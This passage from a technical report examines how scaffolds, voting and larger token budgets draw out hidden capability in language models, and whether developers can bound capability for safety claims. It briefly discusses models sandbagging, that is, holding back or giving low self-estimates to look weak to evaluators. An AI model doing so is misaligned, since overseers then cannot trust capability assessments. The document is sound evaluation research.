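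MathArena has since supplied stronger evidence that the scaffold works by running Huang and Yang's public code on new problems, from a university competition held after the code's release. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd place among 434 human contestants. Huang and Yang also report that GPT-5 and Grok 4 solved the same five Olympiad problems with the scaffold, whereas they scored 38% and 21% in MathArena's Olympiad test.

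Epoch AI interprets the gain as a sign that the models already had the ability. Four months before the Olympiad, its analyst had written that models such as o3-mini had much of what similar problems require and might need only minor improvements. The five solved problems were also easy to medium by Olympiad standards. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and all three models failed it even with the new scaffold.

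### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. On 20 November 2025, the company Poetiq announced a scaffold that refines a model's answers to these puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) verified that Poetiq's system, running on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at about $30 per task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares this with Gemini 3 Deep Think's 45% at $77 per task. Deep Think is a separate Google system, so the nine-point difference does not measure how much Poetiq's scaffold adds to Gemini 3 Pro.

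Poetiq later reported 75% with GPT-5.2 and said it had not specially trained the model. The company measured this score itself, and it might be lower on the official semi-private puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports one observer's objection that the method is specific to ARC-AGI and may not work on other problems. It also reports that performance drops outside the public puzzles, which suggests models have memorised some public data. Neither Poetiq result is a clean same-weights comparison, so the table omits both.

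OpenAI's tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026 does qualify.

| Model and test | First score | Later score | Interval | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, InterCode-CTF | 40 of 100 tasks (2023) | 53 of 85 tasks (December 2024) | at least a year | ten attempts instead of one |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | 0.05 (April 2024) | 1.00 (June 2024) | two months | room to reason, tools, automatic checking, ten attempts |
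| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2, memory corruption | 0.16 (April 2024) | 0.76, or 0.55 on the corrected tests (June 2024) | two months | the same with 20 attempts, plus better crash detection |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO 2025 | 13.3 of 42 points (July 2025) | 5 of 6 problems | under a month with two hints, under three months without | repeated checking and revision, more attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | both in 2026 | reasoning kept between moves, old history summarised |

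### How much the record can support

The table shows that a published score can be far too low, and that outsiders can sometimes discover this within weeks. It is much weaker evidence of gains over the following years, because every later team used methods that were already public when the first score appeared. Palisade used well-known prompting strategies, Huang and Yang built on 2023 research into models that revise their own work, and OpenAI's customers could already use the settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol. These are cases of under-elicitation. Measuring later gains would require running a 2024 model in the best 2026 scaffold and comparing the result with the best that 2024 methods could do.

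Some of the first scores also came from tests that were not meant to find a model's limits. MathArena uses each developer's recommended settings without further tuning, because it aims to compare models fairly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes several cases in which MathArena's own set-up underestimated a model, and says the team now tries to reproduce a developer's reported result before publishing its own. A developer making a safety claim should put more effort into testing than the maintainers of a public ranking do, so the gaps in the table probably overstate how much a careful developer would miss.

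None of the first scores was a developer's finding that its own model fell below a danger threshold. The closest is Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 1.0, where the model solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks. Turtayev and colleagues describe that study as suggesting low capability, but they ran only OpenAI models, so their 95% does not refute what DeepMind found about Gemini 1.0. The benchmarks also differ greatly from real attacks. Project Zero's tests always contained a bug, and the model always reached it in the same simple way, while much of real security research is deciding where to look.

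Selection is a bigger problem. A team that triples a score can publish a paper, but a team that gains two points from a month of work on a scaffold often has nothing it wants to publish. The five rows could therefore come from six serious attempts or six hundred. There is also a bias toward understating the possible gains, because people who find a better way to misuse a model may keep it private. Hardly anyone works on improving a model once a better one is available, so a claim about the older model can stand for years without being tested.

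Some low scores stayed low after serious attempts to raise them. METR's work on GPT-4's scaffold in 2024 produced no statistically significant gain. In Project Zero's buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 with Meta's prompt, with 20 attempts in each case. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain together the several tool calls that Naptime requires. But they also expected the one-sentence change that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash to help GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its low score may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

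None of these studies takes a list of release claims and tries to beat each one, which is needed to count how often such claims can be beaten. A researcher could take every claim from one year, put the same effort into each, and report all the results, including the failures. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if none of 20 claims were beaten, the share that could be beaten with that much effort might still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

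### The debate about overhang

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated online whether released models have a large overhang, meaning capability that nobody has yet drawn out. Those who think so argue that companies move on to the next model before they have properly studied the current one. Most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown at its release, and people have kept learning how to use models better since. On this view, a sceptic's failure to name a task that better scaffolding would unlock proves little, because people in 2022 could not have named most of today's techniques either. To rule out an overhang, a developer has to be better at elicitation than everyone who will work on the model over the next several years.

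Sceptics reply that this was truer of GPT-3 than of recent models. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and already draws out much of the capability that prompts and scaffolds used to add. Models still fail on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code in ways that suggest they lack understanding. A prompt written for one specific task also contains some of its author's knowledge, so part of the gain comes from the author. One sceptic guessed that spending far more on inference might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress, but would cost too much for most purposes.

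The sceptics also proposed a way to estimate the overhang. Developers train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, so performance there is probably close to the model's limit. As a conservative bound, an evaluator could assume that the model would do equally well on messier tasks with proper elicitation. This would be useful for laboratory planning or running a business, where scaffolds have had much less investment. But the method needs a way to match the difficulty of programming and laboratory tasks, and it assumes that performance on the trained tasks has levelled off. AISI's cyber results from 2026 were still rising at 50 million tokens, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

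Another objection is that a more capable model might hold back, becoming gradually harder to elicit with no clear sign to distinguish this from an ordinary failure. The overhang could then grow even as scaffolds improve. Safety arguments often leave this out, treating under-elicitation as either an innocent mistake or deliberate sandbagging that evaluators could detect. The cases in the table don't test this possibility, because in each one the model did better as soon as someone gave it a better set-up.

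The Olympiad result partly supports both camps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a recent reasoning model, and MathArena had already given it 32 tries per problem, so a careless earlier test is unlikely to explain the gain. But even the sceptics expected some under-elicitation on tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as proofs in ordinary language. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI also solved the same five problems that July with a single submission each, and by May 2026 GPT-5.5 was scoring 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The scaffold seems to have let Gemini 2.5 Pro do, less than a year early, what later models could do with less help. That is roughly the lead the sceptic guessed for large inference budgets.

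A lead of that size matters more for a capability claim than for a company choosing a model, which may lose little by waiting for the next one. A model that its developer cleared because it was nine months short of a threshold could cross that threshold with someone else's scaffold.

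## Whether a bound can be derived in principle

A developer would not have to estimate later gains if it could prove that no scaffold or compute budget in a stated class would take a model past the danger threshold. Such a proof could start from the model's architecture, the odds of a lucky output, the errors that build up over a long task, or the minimum computation a task requires. Each gives a bound under certain conditions, but a scaffold can often change the setup so that those conditions no longer hold.

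### Limits of the architecture

A language model has a limited context window, so if it always gives the same output for the same text, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. No finite automaton can multiply numbers of arbitrary length, for example, so the architecture seems to rule out some computations.

External memory removes this limit. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, to a read-write memory. In each cycle, a small program fetched the next prompt from memory, filled in stored values, sent the prompt to the model and saved the values in its reply. Schuurmans used this loop to run a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any algorithm. The machine had two symbols and 15 states, each with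 its own prompt. Because the model's replies did not vary, testing every combination of state and symbol was enough to prove that the simulation was exact. The model got all 29 distinct cases right.

The small program did some of the computation, which weakens the result. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the program. They added the model's output to the end of a long text and moved its context window forward through that text, which served as the memory. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. Earlier theorists had studied chains of thought (reasoning written out step by step) of limited length, but with an unlimited chain, a model can compute anything a computer can.

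The architecture alone therefore sets no limit on what a model can compute with unlimited memory and time. An evaluator can infer little about danger from this, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory is universal in the same sense. In both experiments, people wrote the program and the model only carried it out. Most agents already have a universal computer because they have a shell, so the important question is whether the model can work out which program to run.

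Simulating a computer this way is also extremely slow. If each step of the Turing machine takes 1,000 tokens, the attacker in the inability argument, whose $1,000 buys 200 million tokens, could run 200,000 steps. A laptop would finish that many in a fraction of a second.

### What counts as the model's contribution

If a prompt can hold the program, a scaffold can hold the answer or send the task to a stronger model. Any claimed ceiling on a model's capabilities is false if it covers such scaffolds, so the claim needs a rule for separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

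One rule measures a new model's contribution by comparing the whole system's success rate with the rate when the attacker uses the best model they already have. If the system succeeds 60% of the time with the new model and 55% with an older free one, the new model contributes 5 points. If the scaffold contains the solution, both rates are near 100% and the contribution is near zero, as it should be. This rule suits risk assessment because it measures what a release adds. But if two companies release equally capable models, each adds nothing once the other is available, so both companies could claim a contribution of zero even though the attacker needs one of the models.

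The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, handles this case better. It adds the parts of a system one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each part raises the score when it joins. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it as the reference standard for dividing a HealthBench score among three medical agents. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time alone, the scaffold never succeeds alone, and together they succeed 60% of the time. The model adds 10 percentage points if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so its share is 35 points and the scaffold's is 25. If the scaffold contained the solution and reached the same 60% alone, the model's share would fall to 5 points.

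A developer could not use a model's share in today's scaffold to predict its share in next year's. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for five scaffold components by testing all 32 combinations. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, so gains do not always shrink as components are added. The way components interfered with one another also reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

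Another rule would count only what the model achieves in a scaffold it wrote itself. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes such a test on ARC-AGI-3. Each model started from the same basic coding tools, wrote a complete harness, used it on five practice games and rewrote all the code twice. Across 27 such sequences, scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, and gains on the practice games overstated gains on other games. People who steered the design of their systems have reported maximum scores on all the public games. Attackers can steer the design too, so a model's score in its own scaffold is too low to serve as a ceiling.

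Scaffolds written by stronger models are harder to classify. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a person then runs each scaffold with the weaker model. The stronger model answers none of the test questions, but its understanding of that type of question reaches the weaker model through the code. A developer who wants a ceiling claim to last has to say whether it covers such scaffolds, because stronger models will appear after the release. A claim can also limit how much information about the particular task a scaffold may contain, and the effect of that limit can be calculated using probability theory.

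### The odds of a lucky output

Suppose a scaffold sends N queries to a model and succeeds if any output hits a target. The context for each query can depend on all the earlier outputs. Let p_max be the highest probability of a hit over all the contexts the scaffold can reach. The bound takes two steps:

1. Whatever the earlier outputs were, the next context is one of the reachable ones, so each query hits with probability at most p_max.
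2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so P(any hit) ≤ N × p_max.

The second step does not require the queries to be independent, so the bound holds however the scaffold chooses its next query. If p_max is one in ten million and the attacker can make 100,000 queries of 2,000 tokens each, the attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time.

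The same reasoning limits how much a hint can help. Someone who writes a scaffold using b bits of information about the answer is in effect choosing one of 2^b scaffolds. If every scaffold written without knowing the answer succeeds with probability at most q, averaged over the possible answers, then the scaffold with the hint succeeds with probability at most 2^b × q. Suppose the target is a random 40-bit code and the model gets one guess. Without a hint, its chance of success is about one in a trillion. A 10-bit hint can raise this to about one in a billion, and a 40-bit hint can reveal the whole code.

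Best-of-N also has a limited effect when measured in bits. To choose an output, the checker has to see it among the N attempts, so best-of-N can make any given output at most N times as likely as before. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, work with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution has moved by averaging the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. They prove that best-of-N moves the model by at most

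log N − (N − 1)/N

Other researchers had used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper limit. For a model that answers yes or no with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however many attempts it makes. The formula's limit is 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) for 100 attempts and 12.8 nats (18.5 bits) for a million. Selecting among whole attempts is therefore an inefficient way to reach an unlikely output, since each extra bit of divergence takes about twice as many attempts.

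The N × p_max bound is true but weak, because p_max is often close to 1. For example, a hit is almost certain if the context contains the answer and an instruction to repeat it. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) argues that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. It calls a model controllable if, for every such sentence, some starting context makes the sentence almost certain. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tests a much easier form of controllability, in which a short added prompt has to steer the model to a single token. Across 5,000 short passages, some prompt of at most ten tokens steered the model to the true next token in more than 97% of cases, for every model tested. These were 2023 models, and producing a single token is far from producing a working solution. The search for such a prompt also requires knowing the target in advance.

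Excluding contexts that contain the answer does not fix the bound, because a scaffold can build a favourable context through legitimate work. After an agent finishes 31 steps of a 32-step task, its context holds all that work, and its next output might complete the task 90% of the time. In that case p_max is at least 90%, even if an agent starting afresh would succeed only once in a million runs. An evaluator could count whole runs instead of single outputs, and multiply their number by the highest success rate per run that any scaffold in the class achieves. But finding that rate means ruling out every better scaffold, which is the original problem. The evaluator can test only some scaffolds, and the best of those gives a lower limit on the highest rate.

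### Tasks that divide into checkable steps

The bound for single outputs also assumes that one output contains the whole target. A scaffold can instead assemble the target from many outputs and check each piece. Suppose a task has nine steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If success can be checked only at the end, the agent completes the task about once in a billion full attempts. If the scaffold can check each step and retry it until it is right, each step takes ten tries on average and the task takes about 90. With 200 tries, the agent finishes more than 99% of the time.

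Measured in information, both methods do the same amount of selection. Making a one-in-a-billion outcome certain shifts the model by log 10^9, or 20.7 nats. Making a one-in-ten step certain shifts it by log 10, or 2.3 nats, and nine such steps also add up to 20.7. The best-of-N limit still holds, but it applies again at every checked step, so the total can grow with the number of checks instead of the logarithm of the number of attempts.

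The number of tries needed depends on which steps the scaffold can check. If it can check only after every third step, each block of three succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and the task takes about 3,000 three-step tries. If it can check every step but one, it has to retry the unchecked step together with the next, and the task takes about 170 tries. A developer who measured only the one-in-a-billion rate could misjudge the number of tries an attacker needs by a factor of more than a million, depending on what feedback the attacker can get.

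The hardest step accounts for most of the tries a task takes. If eight steps succeed 10% of the time and the ninth succeeds once in a million, the task takes about a million tries even with perfect checks. A developer could therefore support a claim that a model can't do a task by showing that it almost never gets one step right, without testing the whole task. This works only if the step stays that hard in other scaffolds.

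Someone also has to divide the task into steps, which supplies part of the solution. The agent must also be able to retry a failed step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents restored after an interruption sometimes repeat actions they have already completed, including payments. An agent that could not undo a wrong payment could not retry that step without consequences.

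### Errors that build up over a long task

Compounding error would limit the length of task a model can complete if each step failed independently with probability ε and any mistake ruined the task. The model would then complete s steps with probability (1 − ε)^s. With a 1% error rate, it would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Its 50% horizon would be 69 steps, and only a lower error rate could lengthen it.

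Real agents do not fit the assumption of independent error per step well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls it a useful null model but "not an empirically confirmed law". It describes runs that tend either to go well or to derail completely, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds moderate evidence that one error makes later errors more likely, and that symptoms often appear many steps after the failure began. On this evidence, long tasks can go worse than the formula predicts.

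*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines three domains and concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. If so, a scaffold that finds and corrects the first mistake can let a model complete longer tasks even if its error rate stays the same.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole sequence went wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

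Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and has to return the next move and the resulting position. The system discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these are signs that the model has become confused. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and a single wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

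1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance that voting picks the right answer at a given step approaches 1 as the required lead, k, grows, provided that each vote's chance of being right, p, is above 50%. With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues saw on short replies, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of completing a million steps. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate a lead of four votes is enough for a task about 1,000 times longer.

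GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, solved the 20-disc puzzle without a mistake when each move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The system used voting in place of checking and got no feedback on whether a move was right. The result refutes the general claim that a fixed error rate caps the length of task a model can complete.

The demonstration also relied on conditions that most tasks lack. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and defined what a step was, so it never had to plan. They say that finding a good decomposition and extending the method to insights and plans remain open problems. The steps were also nearly uniform in difficulty, and the model rarely made the same mistake twice, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

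Voting fails when a model consistently makes the same mistake at a step. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to under 2%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a line of squares. For n of 12 or more, OpenAI's o4-mini went wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps and made almost no mistakes elsewhere. With one call per move and voting, it solved the puzzle 76% of the time for n = 11, 16% for n = 12 and never for n = 13.

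After Pushkin and Abbé changed the scaffold, o4-mini solved n = 12 in 56% of runs and n = 13 in 76% with the same weights, though an evaluator might have taken 12 as its limit before the change. When the first votes on a move disagree, the new scaffold has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. It rejects predictions that conflict with moves already made and counts votes across the overlapping ones. The hard steps differed from model to model, so a scaffold that combines several models might do better still. The experiment barred external tools, and Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models which fail such puzzles move by move can write a short program that solves them.

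Combining models has limits too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the error rate that remains after unlimited majority voting when the voters' errors are correlated. Using correlations measured between open-weight models from different families, it calculates that a committee of agents that are each 80% accurate would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, or 21% to 90% as often as a single agent. With a 4% error rate per step, the committee would complete 100 independent steps less than 2% of the time.

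This floor applies only to voting, though. A compiler or a test adds evidence that doesn't come from the models, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends counting independent sources instead of votes. Models are poor substitutes for such evidence, since the best one located only 11% of the errors in a benchmark of recorded agent runs. Compounding error still limits a model when it consistently makes a mistake that nothing outside it can reveal.

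### Behaviour within the model's reach

Another approach starts from everything a model might plausibly output and asks which capabilities are already there. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, do this for further training, which changes the weights, but their distinction also bears on scaffolds. Training assigns each output y an energy E(y), which is low for wanted behaviour. They write the goal as minimising the average energy plus β times the KL divergence from the original model p₀, a quantity with the same form as free energy in physics. The distribution that does so is

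q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(−E(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind only multiplies probabilities the model already had, so an output that starts at zero stays there.

Language models assign some probability to almost any string of tokens, so the set of outputs a model could possibly produce is not a useful ceiling on its capabilities. Li and Liu therefore define accessible support as the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets. They say training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour already in this set more likely, and creates one when it enlarges the set. They distinguish behaviour the model produces reliably from behaviour in the "tails", which appears only after many samples, behaviour behind barriers, which requires a sequence of unlikely intermediate steps, and behaviour that is entirely out of reach.

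Li and Liu list search, verifiers and tools among the ways to cross these barriers, and all three work with fixed weights. By their definition, a scaffold can therefore create a capability without further training, so the bare model's accessible support is not an upper bound on what the model can do with a scaffold.

Measuring accessible support is also difficult. Li and Liu say that it has no unique estimator and depends on the model, the way it picks tokens, the scoring method and the compute budget. Their main test for behaviour in the tails is to sample the original model many times and check whether the behaviour appears. Finding it shows that it is within reach, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that it is out of reach, because it may be too rare to appear in the sample and a different prompt could make it more common. Evaluators can extrapolate from rare successes to larger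 numbers of attempts, but only for the set-up they sampled.

### A minimum cost for each task

A developer might instead argue that a task needs more tokens than the attacker can buy, based on AISI's finding that the fewest tokens any agent used on a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. Its rounded figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. If those were firm minimums, an attacker with 200 million tokens could not complete a one-week task.

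The figures are too imprecise for that. AISI's steepest fitted trend is proportional, which agrees with all three only if an hour of work takes about 25 million tokens. But AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, became possible at a budget of about 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens, well within the attacker's budget. AISI notes wide variation around the trend and has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

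The measured minimum is the fewest tokens used in any success observed so far, so further attempts can only lower it. AISI suggests it may fall as models improve or in fields where the work is easier to compress. Scaffolds can also lower it when the weights are fixed. OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens on ARC-AGI-3 to about a sixth by keeping its reasoning and summarising its history. Tools can save far more. MAKER took more than three million model calls to solve the 20-disc puzzle, but a model that can run code needs only enough tokens to write a short program.

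The true minimum for a task would be the shortest series of model outputs that completes it with the available tools. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, so a developer cannot expect to calculate this minimum. It is probably small for most tasks, because a short command can start a very long computation. Finding that command is harder for the model, and the time a person would need for the task does not set a lower limit on the search.

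### Where a bound does hold

A bound holds when the target is independent of everything the model can learn. If someone generates a random 128-bit key and keeps it out of the training data, the context and the tools, each guess is right with probability 2^−128. A trillion guesses succeed with probability of about 3 in 10^27, whatever the scaffold. Dangerous tasks are rarely like this, because the facts that determine whether software has a flaw or a laboratory method works are often public or discoverable, so a better scaffold can help the model find them.

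Testing every input also gives a proof when the list of possible inputs is short and the model always answers each one the same way. Schuurmans used this method on the 29 cases of the Turing machine. A developer could do the same for a product that lets users choose from 500 fixed questions, but not for one that accepts free text.

For a general-purpose model, the N × p_max bound requires several restrictions at once. The developer must cap the number of queries, which is possible while it hosts the model, although a customer might open several accounts. It must also fix the list of tools and exclude scaffolds that contain the answer. The task must require a complete solution in one output, with no way to test parts of it. Even then, p_max comes from an assumption about untested contexts.

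The compounding-error bound holds only if the agent gets no feedback before the end, cannot retry a failed step and makes its mistakes too consistently for voting to remove them. Whether feedback and retries are available depends on the task, not the model. An attacker who can build a realistic copy of the target may be able to get both by practising and checking each step on the copy.

No one has a theory of deep learning that could do without these restrictions. Such a theory would have to derive an upper limit on the probability of success from a model's weights, for a whole class of contexts, including ones nobody has thought of. It would have to predict which steps stay hard however a scaffold presents them, since o4-mini's apparent limit on Checkers Jumping moved as soon as the model could look ahead. It would also need a precise test for whether a context gives the answer away or only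 helps the model use what it has already learned.

Such a theory would still cover only the model. A solver or database released next year could perform the one step the model cannot, so the developer would also need a limit on future tools. A developer that hosts the model can refuse to connect a new tool to it, but cannot control what customers run alongside the model or what anyone does with published weights.

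## Estimating a ceiling by experiment and extrapolation

A developer that cannot prove a ceiling on a general-purpose model's capabilities can still estimate one before release. The developer can improve the scaffold as far as time allows, raise the token budget, give the model help that a later scaffold might supply, or extrapolate from small tests. Each estimate depends on an assumption about the scaffolds people will build after release.

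### Strong elicitation

METR (2024) set out guidelines for estimating what people could get from a model with a plausible amount of further work, without doing all that work before release. Evaluators need a development set of tasks for improving the agent and a separate test set for the final score. They start with the best available scaffold, which must at least let the model reason, use a command line and manage a long history. The guidelines also call for basic fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools. That changes the weights, so an estimate for fixed weights has to leave it out or report its effect separately.

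The evaluator then reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the failures by cause. A failure counts as spurious only if it has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. METR calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff is a failure whose fix would cause other problems. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step may make more mistakes if it checks less.

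The evaluator keeps improving the agent until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set. If a spurious failure turns up, they either fix it and rerun the task or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Suppose the agent solves 8 of 40 test tasks and 6 of its 32 failures are spurious. Counting those six as successes raises the estimate from 20% to 35%. Fixing and rerunning them would probably give a lower estimate, since some of the runs would later fail for another reason.

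This procedure assumes that later scaffolds will remove the spurious failures and leave most of the real ones. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. METR listed difficulty compressing a long run into the context window as a real failure, but compaction was one of the two changes that later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. An evaluator who followed the 2024 list could have left such failures in the score and underestimated the model.

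The procedure also takes time. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring a large gain within a week. It asks evaluators to vouch only that no known approach would predictably do so, but a ceiling claim has to cover unknown approaches too. METR also suggests using the gains it has measured from its own elicitation to make "very approximate estimates" of how much further elicitation would add to a new model's score. Those gains have varied so much between models and tasks that the estimates could be far off.

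### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough to show what a model can do in a given scaffold. To find one, the evaluator runs the agent with increasing token budgets and records the hardest tasks it solves at each, which AISI calls the model's reach. The budget is large enough when more tokens no longer extend the reach. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that evaluators raise the number of attempts and the length of each run until performance stops improving, and publish evidence of the plateau. It notes that in cyber tests OpenAI gave its o3 and o4-mini models 12 attempts per task, and Anthropic gave 30 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

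A model's success rate can stay flat as its token budget grows and then rise. On AISI's simulated network attack, a success needed 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million would have seen no completions and might have stopped there. Counting how many of the 32 steps the agent finished would show progress even when it didn't complete the attack.

The scaffold can also cause the plateau. Wei and colleagues found that longer runs often added little because of repeated commands and untrimmed histories. A later scaffold that fixes either problem can make the curve rise again. A minimum informative budget therefore applies to one model in one scaffold, and using it to claim a ceiling assumes that future scaffolds will level off at about the same score. Neither AISI nor Wei and colleagues report retesting a plateau with a later scaffold.

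### Extrapolating from smaller budgets

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a thousand of them cost about $10,000. With a limit of 500 million, runs that never succeed would cost ten times as much, and the total for a thousand runs could approach $100,000. To avoid that cost, an evaluator may prefer to extrapolate the curve from runs with lower limits.

The example from AISI, with 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, spans log₂(25), or 4.64, doublings. The gain is therefore about 5.4 points per doubling, and the line through both results is

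success rate at b tokens = 30% + 5.4 points × log₂(b / 50 million)

Extrapolating to 500 million adds another 3.32 doublings and 17.9 points, which gives about 48%. The table shows how this estimate changes if the curve bends. Every row is consistent with both original figures.

| What happens beyond 50 million tokens | Success rate at 500 million |
|---|---|
| Nothing more is gained | 30% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 35% |
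| Each doubling adds a fifth less than the last | 41% |
| Each doubling adds 5.4 points | 48% |
| Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.57, as it has since 2 million | 66% |

With a danger threshold of 40%, the developer would clear the model in the first two rows but not in the others. The straight line is not a cautious choice, because the S-shaped curve in the last row is steeper at this point. The line also cannot hold below about 1 million tokens, where it reaches zero, or above about 400 billion, where it reaches 100%.

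A third measurement, at 10 million tokens, would help to choose between the shapes. The straight line predicts 17.5% there and the S-shaped curve 13.1%, so telling them apart reliably would take several hundred runs. That measurement would not reveal a bend that starts only after 50 million tokens. If the 5% and the 30% each came from 100 separate runs, the straight-line forecast of 48% would have a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 64% from sampling error alone, even if the curve really were straight.

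The evidence on whether the curves bend is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that their agents' gains shrank at large budgets, and conclude that returns eventually become "at most log-linear", which favours the straight line or the rows above it. But they measured solution quality in Elo points, which don't convert directly into success rates. In AISI's cyber tests, the curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, and the newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

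A fitted slope also applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, models how an agent's performance improves with compute. Its scaling exponent depends on the model, prompts, tools, procedure and type of task, so evaluators have to measure it in the conditions they care about. Extrapolating from the current scaffold assumes that a later one will have the same slope and starting point. An evaluator can relax part of this assumption by adjusting for token efficiency. If a later scaffold needs half as many tokens for the same work, 500 million tokens will do what a billion do now. This adds one doubling and raises the forecast from 48% to 53%.

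The forecast also covers only single long runs. An attacker who can recognise success could instead make ten runs of 50 million tokens. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The evaluator can check whether that assumption holds by repeating runs on each task, which costs much less than a run of 500 million tokens.

AISI is developing methods for predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but asking an agent for an estimate is much cheaper. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) has one agent estimate the probability that another agent, built on the same model, will complete a task. The estimating agent sees the task description, sometimes along with a partly finished run or a proposed solution. The agents were overconfident. Overconfidence is the safer error when estimating a ceiling, but a model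 could give low answers to look weak. The model also has no obvious way to estimate what a scaffold that does not yet exist would add.

### Helping the model with part of the task

If an agent never completes a dangerous task, the evaluator can test it on parts of the task. Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways to do this, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) later tested both.

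In the milestone method, the evaluator divides the task into ordered milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

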